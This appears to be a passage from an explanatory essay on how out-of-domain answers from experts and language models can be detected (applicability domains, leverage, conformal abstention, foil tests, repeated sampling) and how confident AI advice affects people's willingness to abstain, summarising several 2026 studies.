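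Overall, greater capability has much more consistently expanded the range of questions models can answer than it has narrowed the gap between their confidence and accuracy outside that range. Comparing o4-mini with GPT-5 mini suggests that this gap depends at least as much on what developers choose to reward as on capability. GPT-5 mini answered about as many SimpleQA questions correctly as o4-mini, but made far fewer errors because it abstained on many of the questions that o4-mini got wrong.

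## How can an out-of-domain answer be detected?

People deciding whether to use an answer from an expert or machine can look for signs that the question was outside that source's domain of competence. The signs they can check depend on the information they have. A toxicologist who has a model's training data can compare a new chemical with the chemicals in that data. A company running a language model may know little about its training text but can measure the model's confidence in each answer. Someone questioning a stranger, or a chatbot on a website, sees only the answers.

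### Comparing a question with the training data

Chemical regulators use quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs), which are models that predict how toxic a substance is from its structure and properties. In the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), member countries agreed that a model meant for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability". Somebody therefore has to write down the model's domain of competence, which is the range of chemicals and effects for which its predictions have a given reliability.

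OECD guidance from 2007 illustrates the idea with the narcotic effect of alcohols. Suppose chemists have measured the effect for ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, and found that it changes linearly with molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it has the same kind of structure and its weight is between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than every alcohol in the data and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain.

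In another family of chemicals, the aldehydes, molecules with more than ten carbon atoms are toxic in a different way from shorter ones, so a formula fitted to the short ones fails for the long ones. Data on short molecules can't show this, just as data on doses up to 10 milligrams couldn't show whether 40 milligrams of the painkiller would help.

### Leverage

Most models use several properties at once, and checking the range of each one separately can miss odd combinations. A chemical may be as heavy as the heaviest in the data and as soluble as the most soluble, even though no chemical in the data was both. Leverage takes such combinations into account by measuring how far an input is from the centre of the training inputs. For a straight-line model with one input and *n* training examples, it is

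*h*(*x*) = 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the average training input. If the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the average is 5.5 and the sum is 82.5, so

*h*(*x*) = 1/10 + (*x* − 5.5)²/82.5.

A common warning limit is 3*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of input properties plus one. Here *p* is 2 and *n* is 10, so the limit is 0.6.

| Input *x* | Leverage | Inside the training range? | Above the limit? |
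| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.35 | Yes | No |
| 11 | 0.47 | No | No |
| 12 | 0.61 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 2.65 | No | Yes |

In ordinary straight-line regression, the standard error of the fitted line at *x* is proportional to the square root of the leverage. The line is therefore about five times as uncertain at *x* = 20 as at the centre of the data. The warning limit is only a convention, and it does not flag an input of 11 even though 11 is outside the training range.

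The standard error also assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so the leverage at 20 is the same whether the real effect keeps rising after 10 or collapses. High leverage shows that a prediction is an extrapolation, but the prediction may still be correct.

Low leverage is even less conclusive, because it can miss gaps in the training data. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. Their average is 5.5, so an input of 5.5 has the lowest possible leverage, although no training input lies between 3 and 8. Methods that estimate the density of the training data in each region can find such gaps, but they also classify fewer chemicals as in-domain.

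Leverage also reflects only the facts that the model uses. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, at one particular position in an ester molecule makes it far more toxic, because it then reacts with large molecules in the organism. If the model's inputs don't record that arrangement of atoms, the new chemical may look ordinary. Meehl's professor with the broken leg would look ordinary too, because his age, subject and personality are the same as the day before.

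Some programs therefore split a molecule into fragments and warn the user about any fragment that wasn't in the training data. This resembles MYCIN's "unrecognized response" and has a similar weakness, because familiar fragments can form an unfamiliar combination. A chemical can also turn into something more toxic inside the body, and the OECD's guidance describes these cases as usually the hardest to identify in advance. One proposed procedure checks whether a chemical's properties are in range, then how similar it is to chemicals the model predicted correctly, then how it acts, and finally what the body turns it into. Predictions that pass all four checks are more reliable, but there are fewer of them.

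Under the framework in OECD (2023), regulators should normally disregard a prediction that is clearly outside the model's domain. They may make an exception if, for example, a laboratory test is technically impossible but they still need a number. For chemicals near the boundary, they decide after separately assessing the prediction's reliability, including how well the model predicts similar substances. New measurements on similar substances can support a prediction that is formally outside the domain. This is sensible because the boundary reflects the data the builders had, and the model may also be accurate outside it.

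Input checks would have caught the 40-milligram dose but probably not the main failure of Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals were using that model to answer a different question from the one it was trained to answer, and comparing inputs can't reveal that mismatch.

### Answering only above a threshold

An examiner who can see a system's confidence can set a threshold below which the system abstains. Researchers call this selective answering. They judge it by its coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and by its selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong.

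Suppose a well-calibrated system answers 100 questions, 40 of them with 95% confidence, 30 with 70% and 30 with 40%.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 100% | 71 | 29 | 29% |
| 70% | 70% | 59 | 11 | 15.7% |
| 95% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 95% avoids 9 wrong answers but gives up 21 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

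If the system also answers ten out-of-domain questions with 95% confidence and gets four right, eight of its 50 answers at the highest threshold are wrong, and the selective risk rises from 5% to 16%. No threshold can remove the new errors without also removing the best in-domain answers. Selective answering detects out-of-domain questions only if the system is less confident about them, which does not happen in out-of-domain overconfidence.

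Even a perfect confidence signal has a price. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates the minimum. If a system is wrong on a share *μ* of all questions and the user will accept a selective risk of at most *α*, the system must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of them. The best possible filter withholds only wrong answers. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%, it has to withhold about 16 of them, leaving about 8 wrong among 84. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the five models that Kotte averaged were wrong 80% of the time. To reach the same target there, they would have to abstain on at least 78% of the questions, and more in practice, because real filters also withhold right answers.

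### Conformal abstention

The threshold in the example worked because the system was calibrated. Conformal abstention chooses a threshold without assuming this, by trying it out on questions with known answers. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, describe the procedure. The examiner collects *n* calibration questions, records the system's confidence and whether each answer was right, and picks the lowest threshold for which

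(wrong answers given + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%. The extra 1 allows for the new question, whose answer might also be wrong.

The method guarantees that the system will give a wrong answer to a new question with a probability of at most *α*, averaged over the possible sets of calibration questions. This guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but a useless signal leads to a very high threshold, so the system abstains nearly all the time.

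This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions the system answers. Suppose a system answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong. It then answers 5% of all questions incorrectly, which meets a 5% limit, but any answer a user receives has only a 50% chance of being right.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to bound the more useful quantity, the probability that an answer is right given that the system answered. Their bound is based on Bayes' rule:

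P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered).

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions. If a filter lets it answer 65% of all questions and keeps 90% of its right answers, then 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.65, or about 83%, of the answers it gives are right. A better confidence signal would keep more of the right answers while the model answers the same share of questions. To get a better signal, Xu and colleagues measured how much a model's stored knowledge changed its internal activity as it processed a question, and used this to adjust its confidence. Across six datasets, 75% of the answers given were right on average, the best result among the methods they compared.

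### When the questions change

Conformal methods assume that the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same source ensures this. If the examiner calibrates on trivia and users then ask about drug interactions, the guarantee no longer holds. Out-of-domain questions often differ from the calibration questions in this way.

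Including some out-of-domain questions in the calibration set, in the right proportion, restores the guarantee, but only on average over all questions, as with the expert who was calibrated over 100 questions. Suppose 5% of questions are out-of-domain and the system answers 60% of those wrongly. It can still meet an overall limit of 5% wrong answers if it answers no more than about 2% of the other questions wrongly. Someone who asks an out-of-domain question would still have a 60% chance of getting a wrong answer.

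Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt calibration to new questions by giving more weight to the calibration questions most like them. Their method has the system give a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a target rate, with a larger set when the system is less sure. To calculate the weights, the method turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell the calibration questions from a batch of new ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a calibration question an 80% chance of being new, that question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. One with a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25. On multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, the sets contained the right answer at the target rate more reliably than with the standard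 method.

Weighting the calibration questions has the considerable advantage of not requiring answers to the new questions, but it does require a batch of them. It is therefore better suited to a company that knows its chatbot is moving from one kind of customer to another than to a user with one strange question. Weighting also can't make up for topics missing from the calibration questions. If none are about drug interactions, the closest ones may be about chemistry, and the system may be much better at those.

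Kotte calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used it on another without any such adjustment. The selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials, and in the other two the system abstained on almost every question. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better with any of the seven settings Kotte tried. These were severe tests, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the questions in every new dataset.

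Another method met the target in all 16 trials, but it had to be given the right answer to every question, including those on which the system had abstained. Kotte proves that a method given feedback only on whether its own answers were right cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary changes unless it never answers.

### Training a model to abstain, or filtering its answers

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know", or leave it unchanged and use a separate filter to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, an open language model.

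They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with rewards rescaled from the exam scoring that discourages guessing. The model received 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one, and zero for abstaining, where *t* is the required confidence. They tried four versions of the training, each with three random starting points.

The calibrated filter used 500 questions with known answers to adjust the untrained model's true-or-false judgement of its own answer. Terven and colleagues also trained a selector, a separate add-on, on 8,000 examples to judge whether an answer was right. They used NQ-Open only to test transfer from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

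The results below are averages for required confidences of 65% and 85%. The score is per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Selective risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Selective risk | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best of the four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
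| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, every trained version scored lower than the calibrated filter on average, though all of them did far better than the original model. The effects of the changes in training varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues consider them inconclusive. One possible reason is that the training compared each response with others to the same question. If none of the eight sampled responses was an abstention, the penalty lowered all their scores equally, so the model couldn't learn from them that abstaining would have been better. The training also used only 504 questions. These results are therefore weak evidence against training in general, particularly as rewards for reporting uncertainty improved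 two other small Qwen models.

The selector did clearly better than the filter on TriviaQA, answering more questions with fewer errors. Much of the difference came at the 85% threshold, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions, both correctly, while the selector answered about 21% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong.

On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than a system that never answers. At the 85% threshold, only about 66% of the selector's answers were right. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did (an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65), so what it had learned about good answers partly carried over. But the threshold depends on the selector's probabilities, which were too high.

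Grading errors caused some of this failure. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a list, and a partial review found correct answers that it had marked wrong. With the corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.40, which isn't clearly different from zero. The reviewer checked only 150 responses and worked from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, so the true score could be somewhat higher or lower. Both datasets consist of short factual questions in English, so the change between them is much smaller than a move from trivia to medicine would be.

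An, Lou and colleagues (2026) had more success with training. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, they point out that the usual training examples are partly mislabelled, because questions the model guessed correctly are counted as questions it can answer. They used a model's internal activity to estimate whether it could answer each question, and trained it only on the clearest 25% of cases. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, rises when a model answers questions it originally got right and when it abstains on those it got wrong. After training on TriviaQA, a version of Llama 3 scored 77.1 on new TriviaQA questions, 64.0 on Natural Questions (the source of NQ-Open) and 30.7 on SimpleQA. Training without this selection gave 74.4, 58.7 and 25.4.

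The improvement therefore carried over to other datasets, but the decline from one dataset to the next remained. An and colleagues compared their method with other ways of getting a model to abstain, not with an outside filter like Terven's, so we can't tell from the two studies which approach is better.

### Foils and signal detection

An examiner who sees only answers can mix foils (invented items) with real items and count how often the respondent claims to know each kind. Respondents may claim to know a foil because they are poor at telling real items from invented ones, or because they are too ready to say yes. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates these two reasons.

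The theory assumes that each item produces some feeling of familiarity, and that real items feel more familiar on average. The respondent claims to know anything above a certain level of familiarity, called the criterion. If the familiarity of real items and of foils follows two normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

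Here *H* is the share of real items claimed and *F* the share of foils claimed. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is about 0.84. The criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2,

and a negative value means that the respondent is lax.

| Respondent | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | *d*′ | *c* |
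| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Ben | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| Carla | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | +0.64 |

Anna claims twice as many foils as Ben because she says yes more readily, but she is just as good at telling real items from invented ones. Subtracting the percentage of foils claimed from the percentage of real items claimed gives 40 points for all three respondents, even though Carla discriminates better.

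The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A penalty for false claims, or a warning that some items are invented, could make Anna as strict as Ben without teaching her anything. To match Carla, she would have to learn more of the subject. Counting only how often a machine accepts foils can mislead in the same way. In PHANTOMBENCH, the models that made the fewest claims about invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

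A foil test needs many items to measure one respondent accurately. The study of invented financial terms used three foils, which was enough to compare groups, but each person could get only one of four scores. Even with 20 foils, a respondent who claims eight might have a true rate of claiming foils anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If someone claims no foils, *z* is infinite, and the examiner has to adjust the counts slightly to get a usable number.

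A respondent can also claim to know a real term without knowing what it means, so *d*′ measures recognition rather than accuracy. A foil test shows how a respondent treats a subject in general, so it can reduce an examiner's trust in all of Anna's answers about finance but can't identify which ones are wrong.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

Repeated sampling, unlike a foil test, can test a single answer. A language model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the tester checks whether the answers agree. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the number of matching answers as the confidence signal for conformal abstention.

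Whether two answers match depends on the question. "London" and "Paris" are different answers to "What is the capital of France?" but equally good answers to "Name a European capital." Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore give the model the question and ask it whether two answers match. Comparing ten answers this way means checking 45 pairs, so they also tried methods that take less computation, such as asking the model once how many of the other answers match a given one.

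Agreement seems to be a better signal than the model's word probabilities in many settings. Kotte compared six confidence signals on eight datasets, and agreement was best at separating good outputs from bad ones on seven of them. Its AUROC on those seven ranged from 0.60, only slightly better than guessing, to 0.82.

The method works because guesses tend to vary. If a model is equally likely to give any of five answers, the chance that ten samples all agree is about 1 in 2 million. But if it has learned a popular myth and gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and in most other cases nine will. Agreement measures only how consistently the model gives an answer, so it can't distinguish a consistent error from knowledge. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a wrong answer when the model is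 completely sure of it.

Repeated sampling would not help detect an out-of-domain answer from MYCIN or the painkiller formula, since both always give the same output for the same input. It has the same limitation with people. Roy Meadow would presumably have reached 1 in 73 million however often a lawyer asked him to repeat the calculation.

Asking a different question about the same thing can sometimes expose an error that repeating the original question misses. For example, an examiner can ask whether a thing exists and where it was discovered, then check whether the answers contradict each other, as one model's did in PHANTOMBENCH. False answers that are consistent with each other would pass this test too, so the examiner would need a source that doesn't share the model's mistake.

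### Why most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when out-of-domain questions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are out-of-domain, and a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. It flags 40 out-of-domain questions and 95 in-domain ones, so only about 30% of the flagged questions are out-of-domain. It also misses ten out-of-domain questions.

The share of real flags depends heavily on how common out-of-domain questions are, even if the detector stays the same.

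| Out-of-domain questions per 1,000 | Flags | Real flags | Share real | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |

A test on equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain questions can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it will be in practice. With 500 of each, 89% of the questions flagged by the same detector would actually be out of domain.

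Whether 30% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If a person checks each flagged answer, they will find one out-of-domain question for every three or four checks, which may be acceptable for medical advice. If the system abstains instead, it loses the right answers among those it flags. Suppose it is right on 95.6% of in-domain questions and 40% of out-of-domain ones, like the expert with 100 questions. Abstaining on all 135 flagged questions would avoid about 28 wrong answers but lose about 107 right ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did nearly four times as much harm as a right answer did good. A real detector may do better, because the in-domain questions it flags are probably harder than average.

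Of the 865 questions the detector leaves unflagged, ten are out-of-domain. That is about 1.2%, compared with 5% of the original set. A user who takes the absence of a flag as proof of competence will trust those ten answers more than they would have without the detector.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more out-of-domain questions. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary questions instead of 10%, it would raise 59 flags, 40 of them correct. If it caught every out-of-domain question but still wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones, it would raise 145 flags, 50 of them correct.

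Combining two detectors, such as an input check and repeated sampling, can also reduce false alarms. Suppose both have the original error rates and err independently. Requiring both to flag a question would produce about 42 flags, 32 of them correct, but miss 18 out-of-domain questions. Accepting a flag from either would miss only two but produce about 229 flags. Independence is a strong assumption because a question that looks ordinary and has a popular wrong answer can easily pass both checks.

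## What does a confident answer do to the person who receives it?

Most people who ask an expert or a chatbot a question have only the answer and the way it sounds to go on. They must decide whether to believe it, look elsewhere or leave the question open. Psychologists have studied how people make this decision when listening to lecturers and witnesses, and more recently when given AI advice that the experimenters knew was wrong.

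### The Dr. Fox lecture

In 1970, researchers at the University of Southern California School of Medicine hired an actor, Michael Fox, to give a lecture, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox and coached him to deliver contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks with warmth and humour. The listeners included psychiatrists and psychologists, and other groups watched a recording. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly reported in 1973 that ratings of the lecture were mostly favourable.

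The researchers chose a topic that the audience would know little about. The lecture was therefore outside both the speaker's and the listeners' expertise, and the listeners couldn't compare it with anything they knew. A psychiatrist who enjoyed it might well have noticed similar nonsense in a talk about depression.

Approving of a lecture is also different from believing it. In 2014 Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to students, who again rated it well but, when asked directly, did not think they had learned much. So the lecture is good evidence that a confident manner can win approval for empty content, but weaker evidence that it can make people believe something false. The lecture contained few definite claims to believe. A confident answer to a specific question is more dangerous, because the listener can act on it.

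### Confidence as a sign of competence

In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied how listeners judge a confident speaker after discovering a mistake. People acting as jurors judged two witnesses, one who was confident about everything and one who admitted doubt about one detail. At first the jurors found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both had been wrong about that detail, they found the one who had expressed doubt more credible.

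Listeners can therefore reward good calibration, but only if they find out which answers were wrong, and outside a courtroom they often don't. A patient who takes an ineffective vitamin for a cold will recover anyway, and may credit whoever recommended it.

People also judge an answer by its length. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative than shorter ones containing the same information. When a person writes an answer, its length may be a weak sign of effort or knowledge. But a language model can write a long, fluent answer as easily on a subject it knows nothing about as on one it knows well.

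### Wrong advice about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always abstain, for example by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

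People seldom write about details like these, so a language model trained mostly on text is likely to make them up. The researchers deliberately used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong, so that people who answered more questions because of its advice would be making a mistake. If the advice were usually right, following it would be sensible.

In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the model and others had no AI. Those without AI abstained on 36% of the questions and those with it on 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b, participants who asked for advice instead saw one of three stored answers that the model had given to that question in Study 1a. The abstention rate was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

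The other three studies also varied whether participants earned money for accuracy. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much as a search engine may show an AI summary the user didn't request.

| Study | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
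| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2, unpaid participants with the AI got 10% of questions right, compared with 28% for those without it. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have abstained, they would have got at least as many right as the group without it, so some must have given up answers that they would have got right.

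They also became much more confident. In the unpaid part of Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Without AI, participants got 28% of questions right, so their confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI, their confidence was about 66 points higher than their accuracy.

In Study 4, the unpaid participants got 7% of the answers right, hardly better than the roughly 6% they would have got by copying every suggestion in full. The 6% comes from one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. The comparison is rough because the marking was lenient. For example, a participant whom the AI had wrongly told that Monica drives a Fiat could still get the point by writing "a car".

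### What payment changed

Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for abstaining. Answering therefore raised their expected earnings only when they were more than 50% likely to be right.

Payment made people rely on the AI somewhat less. In Study 2, those who could ask for advice did so on an average of 4.93 of the six questions when paid and 5.44 when unpaid. In Study 3, which reminded participants of the payment before every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. In all three studies, paid participants with AI scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher than unpaid ones. Without AI, payment improved accuracy only in Study 2.

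Payment did much less to restore abstention. Among people with AI, it had almost no effect in Study 2 and raised abstention by about six percentage points in Studies 3 and 4. Even when paid, people with AI abstained on no more than 8% of the questions, while paid participants without AI abstained on 21% to 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but they found no significant evidence of this. The effects of AI and payment were largely independent, and AI's was much larger.

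Participants lost money by abstaining too rarely. In Study 2, the average paid participant with AI got about 17% of the questions right and 81% wrong, for a loss of 38 cents over six questions. The average participant without AI lost about 7 cents. Even people without AI guessed more than they should have, since abstaining every time would have cost nothing and only about 42% of the answers they gave were right.

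A small payment led people to use their own judgement more, so the researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity to. The payments were too small to show what people would do when a mistake could make them lose their job or damage their health.

### A lower threshold or misplaced trust?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people could also keep the same threshold and trust the AI too much. Someone who is 76% sure has no reason to abstain, even when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer. The confidence ratings in Study 2 fit the second explanation well.

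The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If AI lowers people's threshold for answering, they need encouragement to admit ignorance. If they trust AI too much, they need a better idea of which questions it gets wrong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers list misplaced trust among the possibilities still to test.

Participants' trust in the AI was understandable given what they knew. They had no record of the model's answers to film questions, and nobody told them that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. They had probably seen AI answer other questions well and extended their trust to a subject where it wasn't warranted. A patient makes a similar mistake by assuming that a good chemist also knows about cancer.

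Participants trusted the AI more than people usually trust advisers. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own view towards another person's advice, though moving halfway would be more accurate. However, someone with no memory of Monica's car has no view of their own to move from. The experiments also didn't test the same wrong answers from a human adviser, so they don't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

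In July 2026 the researchers put the questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were often right. All three correctly answered that Asenath has a pet cat in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, for instance, while Step 3.5 Flash had suggested a monkey, a falcon and a dove. None correctly identified Monica's car, a blue Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was that she had no car of her own, and Claude's was a different Toyota.

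A person using one of these newer models would therefore probably have answered more of the six questions correctly than a person without AI. The fall in accuracy in the experiments depended on the choice of questions and model, so it isn't an estimate of how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. It is also unclear how often people would abstain when the AI's advice is usually right. The AI's good record could justify answering more often, but it could also make people less likely to notice the remaining errors.

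### Puzzles with tempting wrong answers

Film details are hard to work out by thinking, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that participants could solve for themselves. Its three experiments had seven questions from a test in which an obvious answer comes to mind but is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

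Some participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as opposed to giving a tool part of a task while still thinking about it.

The first study had 359 participants. Those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to an AI assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

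That 79.8% probably overstates how many people the assistant misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those counted as following wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of harm, but it includes puzzles on which participants never consulted the assistant, so the effect when they did was probably larger.

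Average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it, a difference of about 12 points. If the assistant was wrong about half the time, participants with AI got about 51% of all the puzzles right, only about 5 points more than without AI. People whose assistant made more errors were not significantly less confident. As in the film experiments, access to AI made people more confident without making them much better at noticing when they were wrong.

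Shaw and Nave's second study gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who used AI at least twice, time pressure reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Even under time pressure, those who received right advice did much better than people with unlimited time but no AI, who got 46.9% right. Someone in a hurry can therefore gain a lot by asking a reliable source.

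### Learning that the adviser was wrong

In the third study, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious.

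But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice, even though many must have learned that earlier advice was wrong. In research on "algorithm aversion" that Shaw and Nave cite, by contrast, people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. People may have kept following the assistant because it was also often right, so giving it up completely would have meant losing correct advice.

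The study changed payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which did more. Payment without feedback had a modest effect in the film experiments, but another difference between the tasks may matter more. People can check the tempting answer to the bat puzzle by adding 10 cents to $1.10 and seeing that the total is $1.20, but they can't calculate the colour of a uniform. Motivation therefore helps most when people can check the answer, which they often can't do when they ask about another field.

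Across the three studies, people who trusted AI more also followed it more often when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a test of reasoning, or who reported enjoying mental effort, were less affected. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone less trusting would improve their decisions. A person who distrusted every answer would also reject the correct ones. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

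### What an explanation leaves out

Some experiments deliberately give people wrong advice to test how they respond to a mistaken adviser. Steyvers and colleagues studied whether readers can tell when a model is likely to be wrong, using the AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' explanations scored only between 0.59 and 0.60. Most of the information about which answers to doubt was therefore lost between the model's calculation and the reader's judgement. To these readers, the models were like experts with low resolution, who sound much the same whether they are right or wrong.

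Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations don't convey a model's doubt. People who rate responses during training may prefer detailed, convincing ones, and the model learns to produce them. Alternatively, once a model has given an answer, the words most likely to follow are those that support it. A person defending a choice they have just made may similarly become more certain of it.

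*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity could predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, even when nobody had asked about confidence. The pattern of activity that the formula used was nearly unrelated to the one that controlled the model's stated confidence. Adjusting the second pattern so that stated confidence fit the predicted accuracy improved calibration. Developers may thus be able to give users a useful signal that ordinary answers leave out.

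### Does expertise protect the recipient?

People with relevant knowledge should be harder to mislead, because they can compare the advice with their own answer. Feeling knowledgeable doesn't seem to be enough. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in ten subjects. For GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated themselves above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the difference was not statistically convincing. Calibration was also about the same in both groups.

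These participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show that real expertise is useless. The experiments on films and puzzles also didn't test professionals on their own work. A radiologist reading a scan can compare the AI's suggestion with training and years of cases that someone guessing Monica's car lacks.

But professionals often consult a source because they don't know enough themselves, as a general practitioner using MYCIN would have done. Professionals who judge their own accuracy poorly, like the medical residents described earlier, would also have trouble deciding when to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

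People's ability to resist bad advice may also decline as they use a system. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy suggesting that physicians who repeatedly defer to the system could become worse at diagnosis without it. Even if the system's advice is usually good, following it for years might leave a physician less able to overrule it when it is wrong.

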